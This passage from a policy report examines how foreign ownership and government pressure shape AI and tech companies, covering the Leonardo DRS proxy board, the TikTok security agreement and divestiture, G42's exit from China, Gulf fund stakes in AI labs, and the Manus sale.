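The independence rules also generally disqualify candidates who have worked for Leonardo or DRS, but not those who have worked for the US government. The five proxy holders who signed the 2025 agreement included George Casey, a former Army chief of staff, and Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser. Such people know how to handle secrets and may well disagree with the officials in office, but they are less likely than most directors to see the Defense Department as a threat to the company. They must also remain eligible for a security clearance, which the government can refuse.

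Proxy holders must also, by law, act in good faith in a way they believe serves the US national interest. They should serve the company and its shareholders only where that is consistent with that interest. An earlier version of Leonardo DRS's *Amended and Restated Proxy Agreement* defined the national interest to include reliable performance of contracts that involve classified information.

Suppose a foreign-owned AI lab did classified work but refused to let its models control fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon demanded that use, the lab's proxy holders could legally keep the limit as long as they honestly believed it served the national interest. But officials could argue that the refusal made the lab an unreliable contractor and take their contracts elsewhere, and the proxy holders would have little power to stop them.

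A proxy board would be more useful against a foreign owner that wanted the lab to abandon a safety commitment. The owner could not order the directors to release a model early or hand over its technical details. In this respect, proxy holders resemble the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trustees don't need a defence agency's approval.

The owner could still put pressure on the lab through its financing. A lab with the same terms as DRS could probably rent computing power without the owner's consent, because ordinary dealings with suppliers are exempt from the limit on large purchases. But it would need consent to borrow more than planned or to issue a new class of shares. A lab that depends on outside capital to pay for computing power might find it hard to resist an owner with those vetoes, even if the owner had no vote on safety policy.

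### AI labs and the proposed rule for unclassified contracts

DCSA's guidance does not name the companies that have these agreements, so it does not show whether any AI lab is among them. DRS's agreement is public because the company is publicly traded and must disclose important contracts. A privately held lab could have an agreement that outsiders never see.

A lab whose foreign investors held small stakes and could not elect a director would probably need only a board resolution. A proxy board would be likely only if a foreign company or government took effective control of a lab that wanted highly classified work. Investments by the US hyperscalers do not raise the problem of foreign ownership.

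On May 7, 2026, the Defense Department proposed extending FOCI review to unclassified contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. The requirements previously applied only to companies with facility clearances (Holland & Knight, 2026). Contractors would have to tell DCSA who ultimately owns them and whether they are under FOCI, and those that are might have to take measures to counter it. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the rule would affect more than 37,000 companies and other organisations, nearly 20 times as many as before.

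Congress called for the change in its defence legislation for 2020. The department argues, in a statement quoted by Venable (2026), that foreign adversaries have used their influence over contractors to obtain sensitive unclassified information. CODSIA (2026), which represents defence industry associations, supported the aim of protecting national security and sensitive data in its comments on the proposed rule. The comment period closed on July 6, 2026, and the department then had to consider the responses before putting the rule into effect.

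The proposed rule's effect on AI labs would depend partly on whether the Defense Department treated their models as commercial products. According to Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026), the rule would generally exclude commercial contracts, but not always. If it covered a lab's contract, the department could learn about foreign shareholders whose passive stakes CFIUS has no power to review. The department could then ask the lab to limit those shareholders' influence as a condition of the contract, even if the lab never handled classified information.

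## TikTok's rejected security agreement and forced sale

The Italian company Leonardo can own DRS because a contract keeps it away from American secrets. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app TikTok, proposed a similar arrangement in which government-approved managers would run TikTok's US operations and an American company would inspect its code. US officials rejected the offer, and Congress then passed a law that led to a sale.

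TikTok is not an AI lab, but it uses machine-learning models to choose the videos its users see, and engineers in China help update the software. A government that distrusted an AI lab's owner would face much the same problem of controlling complex, constantly changing software by contract.

The case is also unusually well documented. CFIUS's confidentiality rules stopped covering the talks once it had referred the case to the president, and the later lawsuits made much of the evidence public. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I* (2024) includes a redacted copy of the draft agreement. *Joint Appendix Volume II* (2024) contains a sworn declaration by David Newman, then the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's national security division, explaining why the government rejected the agreement. Newman was defending the government's position in court, and parts of his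 declaration remain classified.

### From the 2020 sale order to the 2022 draft

In November 2017 ByteDance bought Musical.ly, another video app, and the following August it moved most of Musical.ly's users to TikTok. CFIUS sent ByteDance its first questionnaire in October 2019, almost two years after the purchase. ByteDance filed a formal notice at the committee's request in May 2020 and proposed remedies twice that July. CFIUS found these remedies insufficient and referred the case to President Trump on August 1.

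On August 14, 2020, Trump ordered ByteDance to sell everything that supported TikTok in the United States and to give up its data on US users. He had also used emergency economic powers to ban certain dealings with the company, but federal courts blocked that ban because it exceeded his authority. ByteDance challenged the sale order too, and in February 2021 an appeals court paused the case so the new Biden administration could negotiate. The government did not enforce the order in the meantime.

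Axios' *Scoop* (2020) had already reported on a compromise plan in which Oracle, a US software and cloud company, would review TikTok's code and every update to it, while a government-approved board oversaw the US business. Officials and ByteDance exchanged scores of drafts over the next two years. TikTok submitted what it called its final proposal on August 23, 2022.

### What the draft agreement would have done

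The 90-page draft relied on a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, which would run the app in the United States and control access to Americans' data. The government would approve its senior managers and its three directors, none of whom could have ties to ByteDance. Lawfare explains that the subsidiary's board would report to CFIUS, not to ByteDance. But ByteDance would still own the subsidiary through TikTok's main US company, and would fill two of the five seats on that company's board.

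Ama Adams, a lawyer quoted by Ropes & Gray (2023), considered the draft's inspection rights and outside monitor fairly typical of CFIUS agreements, but she had never seen one go so far in creating a structure with "allegiance to the United States". The nearest parallel is a defence contractor's proxy board, whose members must also put the national interest first.

Under the proposed agreement, Oracle would store TikTok's code and most data about US users in its own cloud. ByteDance's engineers would keep writing the software, but Oracle would check their updates at centres it ran before they reached American users. To make sure users received the code it had checked, Oracle would also assemble the finished app and deliver it to the app stores, according to CyberScoop. A second inspector would examine the code, and an independent monitor and two auditors would check compliance.

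The subsidiary would train and run TikTok's recommendation algorithm inside Oracle's cloud. The subsidiary and Oracle would both check that the algorithm and any videos staff promoted by hand followed TikTok's published policies.

ByteDance could not see personal data about US users except in listed situations, such as a cyberattack or a legal investigation. It could still receive public posts, certain technical and business data, and anything users had agreed to share.

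The government could fine the companies for breaches. It could also order Oracle to stop downloads and updates of the app, a power TikTok called a "kill switch".

### Why officials refused it

ByteDance had told officials that TikTok contained 2 billion lines of code, compared with about 50 million in Microsoft's Windows. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review the code even if nobody changed it, and ByteDance changed it regularly. TikTok replied that Oracle could speed up the work with standard industry methods, and that the draft agreement required Oracle to finish a first review within 180 days. Both estimates could be right if the faster review was less thorough, and officials doubted that a faster review would be good enough.

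They also argued that even a perfect review would miss some abuses. TikTok's staff could "heat" a video, showing it to more people without telling them it had been promoted. The company did this for ordinary commercial reasons. If the Chinese government asked for the same treatment for a video it liked, the code would look the same. Reviewers couldn't tell from the results either, because a video critical of US foreign policy might spread for many innocent reasons.

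Auditors could see data going to China, but officials also did not think the auditors could tell legitimate transfers from harmful ones.

The government would therefore have had to rely on ByteDance to follow the agreement, and did not trust the company to do so. Newman's declaration contrasts ByteDance with foreign-owned defence contractors. The Defense Department makes agreements with those contractors when it believes profit is their main motive, because they would lose valuable contracts if they broke the rules. A company controlled by a hostile government might put that government's aims ahead of profit. Chinese law could also require ByteDance to hand over data and keep this secret.

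Officials also pointed to ByteDance's record. Forbes had reported that employees used journalists' IP addresses to track their locations, and that the company fired four internal auditors over it. The FTC had accused TikTok and ByteDance of breaking children's privacy law despite an earlier settlement. The companies settled the resulting case for $400 million in August 2026, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Settles Children's Privacy Case With US for USD400 Million* (2026).

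The power to suspend TikTok did not reassure officials. They could use it only for listed breaches, such as releasing code that Oracle had not reviewed. A suspicion that China was influencing the algorithm was not enough. ByteDance could contest each step. Above all, officials would first have to discover a breach, and they doubted they could.

### TikTok's reply

TikTok's expert on security agreements, Christopher Simkins, accepted for the sake of argument that China was a serious threat. He thought officials had spent too much time describing the threat and too little asking how anyone could carry it out under the new controls. ByteDance could write code, but it could not install that code without review, operate the algorithm or freely feed it data. Inspectors could look for hidden ways into the system without understanding every recommendation the algorithm made. Simkins also noted that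 the government could see more of TikTok's workings under the controls than those of any other large social network in the country.

The *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae* (2024) made a similar case and called the draft's safeguards unprecedented.

Simkins's argument is strongest on the algorithm, because the draft would have taken its day-to-day operation away from ByteDance. It is weaker on data, because the draft let some information flow to China. The draft also assumed the subsidiary's American staff would enforce the rules. Officials predicted these employees would give in to Chinese pressure, but the public record contains little evidence about how they would behave. The government also admitted it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, although it believed ByteDance had censored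 content abroad at China's request.

The two sides disagree about how the talks ended. TikTok's lawyers said the government "ceased any substantive negotiations" after August 2022, according to the Dayton Daily News. Newman listed two meetings that September and several later requests for information, but mentioned no counter-proposal. In March 2023 officials told ByteDance that they would accept only a sale to a trusted buyer, and that development of the code and algorithm had to move out of China.

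ByteDance carried out parts of the draft anyway, without a signed agreement.

### The 2024 divestiture law

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on April 24, 2024, put pressure on ByteDance through its suppliers and distributors. Starting January 19, 2025, it banned app stores from distributing TikTok in the United States and hosting companies from supporting it, with large fines for violations. In *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit recognised that the risk of fines alone might make these companies drop TikTok, even if the government never enforced the law. Congress could use the same method against an AI lab by penalising the cloud companies that host its models.

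ByteDance could avoid the ban through a sale that counted as a "qualified divestiture". The president had to find that the sale would end a foreign adversary's control of the app and prevent any operational relationship between the US business and its former Chinese affiliates, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

The law treats a company as foreign-controlled if owners based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea together hold at least 20% of it, or if such an owner directs it in some other way. It does not cover US-owned labs. The president can extend the ban to other foreign-controlled apps on which users share content if they have more than a million monthly users and he finds that they pose a significant threat.

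ByteDance argued that a sale was "simply not possible". CBS News reported that China had vowed to block the sale of the algorithm, so a buyer would have to rebuild it. In the Supreme Court, the US government did not dispute that it was infeasible for ByteDance to complete a sale by the deadline.

### Why the courts upheld it

The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the government on December 6, 2024. It assumed the law had to pass the strictest test for limits on free speech, which requires a compelling purpose and narrowly tailored means. It found two such purposes: keeping Americans' data from China and preventing China from secretly manipulating what they saw.

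The judges saw the dispute over the draft agreement as a disagreement about risk rather than facts, and they were unwilling to replace officials' judgement on national security with their own. They also thought a sale was better for free speech than the draft, because the draft would have involved the government in the daily running of a major communications platform, whereas new owners could go on showing the same videos.

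In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent on January 17, 2025, two days before the ban began. The justices used a less demanding test and relied only on the danger to Americans' data. Under that test, the government did not have to choose the remedy that restricted speech least, so it could reject the draft security agreement even if the agreement might have worked. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately, accepted that the software's size and complexity might make breaches impossible to detect.

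A foreign-owned lab could therefore offer the government a detailed, plausible security agreement and still have little chance of persuading a court to impose it. A US-owned lab would be in a stronger position, because the Supreme Court called its decision narrow and stressed TikTok's size and its exposure to a foreign adversary. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the Constitution bars the US government from exercising comparable control over a domestic social-media company.

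### The 2026 joint venture

The ban took effect on schedule, but Trump, back in office, delayed enforcing it while his administration negotiated a sale. ByteDance closed the deal on January 22, 2026, and a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the sensitive parts of the US business. Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported the new company's shareholdings from a memo by TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew.

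| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, a US private-equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm | 15% |
| Other members of the new investor group | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance's share is just below the law's 20% limit. The law adds together the stakes of all owners from adversary countries, so even a small Chinese holding elsewhere in the venture could bring the total to the limit. The memo did not name the remaining investors. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) describes the venture as controlled by American investors. The published percentages do not prove that Americans own most of it, since MGX is Emirati and the nationality of more than a third of the holdings is unclear.

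Americans hold a majority of the seven board seats. ByteDance appoints one director, according to TechChannel News' *ByteDance partners Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX to run TikTok’s US app*. NTD's *TikTok US Deal Finalized* lists Chew, Silver Lake's co-chief executive Egon Durban and Oracle executive Kenneth Glueck among the directors.

The venture is responsible for data protection, algorithm security, content moderation and software checks, but according to Caixin Global (2025) it oversees only part of TikTok's US operations. It will license and retrain the recommendation algorithm, according to *TikTok Finalizes U.S. Joint Venture, Ceding Majority Control to Non‑Chinese Investors*, a Particle.news summary of other outlets' reporting. The venture would control the version that Americans use, while ByteDance would presumably still own the original. It is debatable whether such a licence counts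 as forbidden cooperation on the algorithm. The law leaves that decision to the president, and TechInformed reported that Trump had already signed an executive order declaring the plan a qualified divestiture.

Fortune (2026) concluded that the venture largely follows ByteDance's earlier, rejected proposal, with ownership as the key difference. Adam Presser and Will Farrell, who had given evidence for TikTok in the court case, also became the venture's chief executive and chief security officer.

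The government has since accepted the result. In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that an earlier ban on using TikTok on government devices no longer applied to the app. The White House lifted the ban in August, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026). In Masnick, Bode and Gellis's *Stories about*, Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt objected that ByteDance still owned a large stake and that Americans were using the same app as before. The sale changed who governs TikTok's US data and algorithm, but it is much less clear whether it changed the videos Americans see.

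### When conditions on conduct stop being enough

Newman compared TikTok with an imaginary Chinese-owned business near a US military base. Officials could bar Chinese citizens from the site, put guards at the entrance and check the visitor log against camera footage. The rule and any breach of it would be clear, whereas a breach at TikTok could look exactly like normal business.

An AI lab could face either situation. If a distrusted foreign investor held shares in a US lab but took no part in building its models, ordinary access controls could be enough. If the investor's engineers trained the models, an auditor would have to show that nobody had planted a hidden bias or weakness in them. Methods for examining models are still imperfect, and each new version would need its own check, so a security agreement would depend heavily on trust in the owner.

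The 2026 deal complicates this lesson because officials accepted an arrangement much like the one they had called unworkable, though TikTok's software was no simpler under its new shareholders. One explanation is that inspection doesn't have to be as reliable when the majority owners have no reason to deceive the inspectors. Masnick's less generous explanation is that the security fears faded once Trump's friends had a controlling stake. The government's original argument supports the first explanation, but ByteDance's remaining stake and the reported licence make it harder to accept in full.

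### Who chooses the new owners

Under the 2024 law, a sale could lift the ban only if the president approved it, though the law does not let him pick the buyer. The White House used its approval power openly in September 2025, four months before the deal closed, when it announced that Oracle would be responsible for TikTok's data and security and that Americans would hold six of the seven board seats (Madhani, 2025, *U.S. would control TikTok’s board and algorithm under emerging deal with China*).

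The new owners include MGX, which also invests in AI labs, and Oracle, a major owner of AI compute. Such companies have reason to stay on good terms with officials who can approve or block their purchases.

The D.C. Circuit preferred a sale partly because it would keep the government out of TikTok's daily operations. But a government that can reject buyers may not need a role in daily operations to influence a company. If an AI lab were forced to sell, officials who disliked its limits on military use could favour a bidder willing to drop them. The new owners could then change the policy without being ordered to.

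## Gulf state funds, G42's break with China and stakes in AI labs

In 2023, US officials saw G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, as a security risk because of its business in China. They pressed it to leave China, and Microsoft then invested in it on terms that the US and Emirati governments had helped to shape. G42 also helped to found MGX, an investment firm that now owns 15% of TikTok's US venture. Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar own shares in leading US AI labs, and critics think these stakes give the funds' home governments influence even without voting rights.

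### How G42 came to leave China

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother. G42 had drawn scrutiny for alleged ties to the Chinese government and to blacklisted Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg report in the trade journal AJOT. It also used equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. US officials allege that Huawei has ties to China's military and that its devices expose customers to spying (Fortune, 2024). Huawei has long denied this.

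CFIUS could do little about G42 because it reviews foreign investments in US businesses, while officials were worried about what G42 did abroad. Export controls were more useful because G42 could hardly build competitive data centres without the most advanced AI chips, and from October 2023 exporters needed a US licence to ship those chips to the UAE. The Commerce Department could also restrict exports to G42 by name.

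According to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), G42 held private talks with the department's export-control bureau and reached an understanding in 2023 that it would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, but G42's later conduct fits their account.

Congress applied pressure too. On January 3, 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department urging it to consider restrictions on G42. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that by February 10 he had welcomed the news that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that G42's $10 billion technology fund said it had sold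 all its investments in China. Gallagher's letter may have hurried the sales, but G42 had already reached an agreement with the Commerce Department. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company "simply cannot do much more" with its Chinese partners if it wants closer ties with American ones.

G42 also had to remove Chinese hardware. It opened its facilities to Microsoft officials, who watched workers dismantle and discard Huawei equipment, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies report cited by the Lebanese news outlet L'Orient Today. G42's break with China did not extend to the UAE as a whole. L'Orient Today concluded that Abu Dhabi was struggling to distance itself from Chinese technology, and Huawei remains a major supplier of cloud and 5G services in the Gulf.

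### Microsoft's stake and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Al-Monitor (2024) described this as a significant minority stake, although the companies did not disclose its exact size. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft would also supply cloud and AI technology for services that G42 planned to sell to banks, hospitals, energy companies and governments. The deal made Microsoft a strategic investor in G42, much as the hyperscalers are in US labs.

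The White House wanted the deal. Smith said Microsoft had received "strong encouragement from the US government". Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, told Fortune that working with Microsoft instead of Huawei was generally positive and something the administration wanted to encourage.

Microsoft (2024) announced that a "binding agreement" gave both governments assurances about the secure and responsible development of AI. The joint press release, published by wallstreet-online as *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development*, calls it an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement but describes a contract between G42 and Microsoft that they developed in close consultation with the governments. The companies promised to improve the security of their shared infrastructure and to comply with US and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business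 integrity. The deal also placed security restrictions on the AI technology that Microsoft shared with G42, according to a New York Times report cited in Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*.

This arrangement depends on the investor more than a CFIUS mitigation agreement would, because Microsoft is best placed to notice a breach and object to it. Microsoft has a board seat and controls much of the technology. But it also has $1.5 billion invested in G42 and a cloud business to protect, so it has reason to give G42 the benefit of the doubt. US officials can put pressure on both companies through chip licences. If they are unhappy with G42's security, they can delay the next shipment without first proving that anyone broke a contract.

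Of the cases so far, this one offers some of the clearest evidence that a government changed an AI company's conduct. G42 sold its Chinese holdings, changed its equipment and accepted outside oversight. Microsoft's part is easy to overstate, because the Commerce Department had already got G42 to promise to leave China by threatening it directly. Microsoft gave G42 an incentive to keep that promise and gave Washington a partner inside the company.

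G42 also took on new commitments, whereas the Pentagon later wanted Anthropic to drop existing ones. Some of G42's promises added little, because they were promises to obey laws that already applied to it. The limits on sharing technology probably mattered more, because they could keep Microsoft's models and chips from people the US government distrusted.

### What Gulf funds own in US labs

MGX is the most important Gulf investor in US labs. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, which founded MGX with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund with about $385 billion (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). Tahnoon is therefore both the Abu Dhabi official who might want to influence a lab and the investor who could do it.

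But some of the money MGX invests belongs to outside investors. It raised $49 billion for its first fund, partly from pension funds and other large institutions. These investors presumably want a financial return, and could object if MGX damaged one of its portfolio companies for political reasons.

MGX has invested in OpenAI repeatedly. The Abu Dhabi Media Office announced that MGX had made another major investment in the round that valued the lab at $300 billion. In October 2025, MGX bought shares from existing holders in a $6.6 billion sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, Wamda (2025) reported. It then co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in 2026, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). Lead investors usually negotiate the price and terms that the others accept, so MGX may have had more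 say during that round than its shareholding suggests. However, it was one of five co-leads, and the other four named in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) were American.

MGX already owned part of Anthropic when it co-led the company's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. It joined a $65 billion round in May and bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. MGX also took part in a $20 billion round at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

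The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's state fund, also invested in Anthropic. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists it in the February round, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that it joined the next one. The Singaporean state fund GIC (2026) named 24 leading or significant investors in that later round. MGX was among them but the Qatari fund was not, which suggests that it contributed less.

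The size of MGX's Anthropic stake is not public, but it can be roughly estimated from MGX's unrealised gain, which was about $20 billion at the end of the first day of trading. Anthropic was worth between $1.7 trillion and $2 trillion that day, according to figures in Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Although the investment is very large, it therefore represents a very small share of Anthropic, at least about 1% and somewhat more once MGX's original outlay is included.

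Even a much larger stake would not give MGX control of Anthropic, whose founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The exact terms at OpenAI and xAI are less clear, but there is no public report of MGX holding a board seat at any of the three labs. If its stakes are as passive as they appear, CFIUS has no power to review them.

### The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

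Abu Dhabi's first large investment in Anthropic came through the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had bought a stake in the lab before collapsing in 2022. In 2024 the managers of FTX's bankruptcy estate filed to sell most of these shares for $884 million to repay creditors.

The largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which has links to Mubadala. It agreed to buy 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, according to court documents described in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The American trading firm Jane Street bought nearly $100 million worth. DAMAC, a private property group in Dubai, paid $50 million for about 1.67 million shares and says it has bought more in every funding round since.

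These were good investments. Forbes values the Anthropic stake of DAMAC's chairman, Hussain Sajwani, at $1.9 billion and attributes nearly three-quarters of that to the FTX purchase. ATIC bought almost ten times as many shares, which would be worth more than $10 billion today if it kept them all. The reports do not show whether it did, or whether MGX's stake includes them.

Saudi investors reportedly could not take part in the sale. According to The American Bazaar, CNBC had reported that Anthropic declined to take Saudi money. Refusing it cost Anthropic fairly little, because other buyers were available and the proceeds would go to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic as new capital.

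It is harder to explain why Anthropic would object to Saudi Arabia but not Abu Dhabi, which is also an authoritarian monarchy. Saudi buyers may have looked more likely to attract a review, because news had broken only a few months earlier that CFIUS had forced Aramco's fund out of Rain AI. But US officials were also worried about G42's links to China at the time, and Abu Dhabi's state investors were controversial too.

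### Amodei's memo to staff

By July 2025 Anthropic needed far more capital, and Amodei told employees in an internal message that WIRED obtained that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that the plan would enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", but argued that it was hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success".

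This was an awkward change of position for Amodei, who had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, as The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* pointed out. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reported that he now estimated the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest. It took the memo as a sign that companies known for their ethics were abandoning them in the race for money.

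Amodei wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" that would give Gulf governments no say in Anthropic's decisions. But he acknowledged in the memo that an investor's implicit promise to join later rounds could give it some soft power over the company. He proposed finding out how much money Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and refusing any that investors asked for.

The memo shows that a shortage of capital can change a lab's conduct even if no government asks for the change. Anthropic became willing to accept investors it had been reluctant to approach, and about seven months later MGX co-led one of its funding rounds. There is no sign that Anthropic dropped a limit on how customers use its models or released a model early in return. It may also have kept to its 2024 refusal of Saudi money, since the memo concerned the UAE and Qatar, and the investors GIC named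 in May 2026 include no Saudi state fund.

### Leverage through the prospect of future money

A state fund can influence a lab even if it has no votes. Suppose the fund has invested in several of the lab's earlier rounds, and the lab expects to raise money again within a few months. The fund asks the lab to build a data centre in the fund's country or to offer that country's security services a model with fewer restrictions. The fund makes no threat, but the lab's managers know that it could stay out of the next round and that other investors might take its absence as a sign that something was wrong. They may agree to the request, or avoid criticising the government without being asked.

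The two largest independent labs were raising money often enough in 2026 to make this plausible. Anthropic announced its $30 billion and $65 billion rounds about three months apart, and OpenAI had repeatedly gone back to MGX for funding.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. In June, Biddle (2026) objected in an Intercept article, *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, that the paper criticised China at length but never mentioned that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. He saw this as a double standard. The omission could also be self-censorship caused by dependence on a wealthy investor.

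But the omission is weak evidence of pressure, because the paper was about competition with China and few companies volunteer embarrassing facts about their shareholders in a policy paper. To show that MGX had influenced Anthropic, critics would need more specific evidence, such as a draft criticising the UAE that managers softened after a complaint, and no such evidence is public.

OpenAI is a more substantial case. In May 2025, after MGX had become a shareholder, OpenAI announced a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi with G42 and other partners. A state that wanted influence over a lab would have good reason to seek a project like this. But OpenAI might well have made the same decision if MGX had owned no shares, because it badly needed computing power, Abu Dhabi had money and energy to offer, and the US government supported the plan.

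Using its money as a threat would also hurt MGX. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported that MGX wants to manage more than $100 billion. It needs access to the best AI companies to get there. If it had refused to join Anthropic's rounds in 2026, it would have missed much of its $20 billion gain, and other investors would probably have taken its place. A reputation for political demands could also shut it out of later deals. But MGX owns shares in several competing labs, so it could move money between them more easily than a fund that had invested in only one.

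The US government might also try to put pressure on labs through these funds. Abu Dhabi wants American chips, so officials could in theory ask Sheikh Tahnoon to withhold money from a lab that was resisting them. Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026 provide a rough test of this. MGX invested in Anthropic's May round after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and bought more shares in November, after the June export controls on two of the company's models. Officials probably never asked Abu Dhabi to stay away, but if they did, it allowed the investments anyway.

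Anthropic's need for Gulf money has since fallen, and it has enough willing investors to replace one fund. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. Its November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, although the prospectus provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. Bloomberg reported that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available.

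Gulf funds could become much harder for Anthropic to replace if revenue disappoints or investors lose their enthusiasm for AI. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, several times its cash, and expects it to need still more. OpenAI was still preparing for a possible listing in October, so it had more reason to keep its private investors happy.

MGX may also gain leverage over labs by buying the data centres that house their computers. It and its partners have acquired Aligned Data Centers and promised another $5 billion to expand it. In France, MGX plans to develop up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity with the AI company Mistral, which will get priority access, and the public investment bank Bpifrance. An owner of data centres can delay new capacity or decline to renew a contract, which could matter far more to a lab than the votes attached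 to 1% of its shares.

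## Manus: an AI company caught between American and Chinese investment rules

G42 cut its ties with China to win American technology and investment. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, tried something similar in 2025. It closed its offices in China, moved to Singapore and sold itself to the American company Meta. The Chinese government then ordered the companies to reverse the sale, and they did.

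### The move to Singapore and the sale to Meta

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little human help. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). When the agent appeared in March 2025, Chinese state media hailed it as the next DeepSeek, a reference to one of China's best-known AI labs. The agent runs on models from Western companies because Manus does not build its own, according to KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*.

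In May 2025 the American venture-capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. The US Treasury examined the deal, but it struggled to justify its review once Manus had moved to Singapore, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. The Treasury does not appear to have published a result.

Manus shut its Chinese offices that July and laid off dozens of employees. People familiar with the move told reporters that the company had not asked Chinese regulators for approval. By reincorporating in Singapore, its parent could avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. But the move came two months after Benchmark's investment, so it cannot fully explain why the Treasury's case was weak.

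Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025, for more than $2 billion, to strengthen its work on agents. A Meta spokesperson addressed the most obvious American objection to the deal by saying that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" and that Manus would stop operating in China (Fortune, 2025).

### American rules on investing abroad

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in US businesses. Since January 2, 2025, a separate Treasury programme has restricted American investment in foreign companies linked to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on chips, quantum technology or AI. American investors must report some deals to the Treasury and may not make others. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) explains that officials worry about both the money and the other benefits American investors often bring that help a company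 succeed. The Treasury received about 100 reports in the programme's first 21 months.

A chart by Pillsbury sets out which AI deals an investor must report. The rule applies if the company is developing a system:

- designed for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance;
- intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, testing computer defences or controlling robots;
- trained with more than 10^23 computational operations.

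The rule bans investment in developers of more sensitive systems, which it also defines by their use and the amount of computing power that went into training them.

These tests fit companies that train models better than companies that build products on other companies' models. Manus had not trained the models behind its agent, and a general-purpose assistant does not obviously fall under any of the listed uses. Benchmark could therefore have argued that it did not even need to report its investment.

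On December 18, 2025, eleven days before Meta bought Manus, Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act extends the programme to more countries and to supercomputing and hypersonic systems. It also requires the Treasury to set up a process for finding deals that investors have not reported, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. Investors will be able to ask confidentially whether a planned deal is allowed, as Latham & Watkins (2025) noted. The old rules stay in force until the Treasury replaces them, which it must do by March 13, 2027.

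The Treasury proposed the new rules on October 22, 2026. *US Treasury moves to curb AI, chip and biotech deals* (Stan, 2026) reported that they refer to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order in which President Trump renamed the technology. The change in what the rules cover matters more than the new name.

| | Rules in force since January 2025 | Rules proposed in October 2026 |
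|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | The same, plus Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| AI investments to report | Systems for listed uses or above the computing threshold | None, because the ban would replace reporting |
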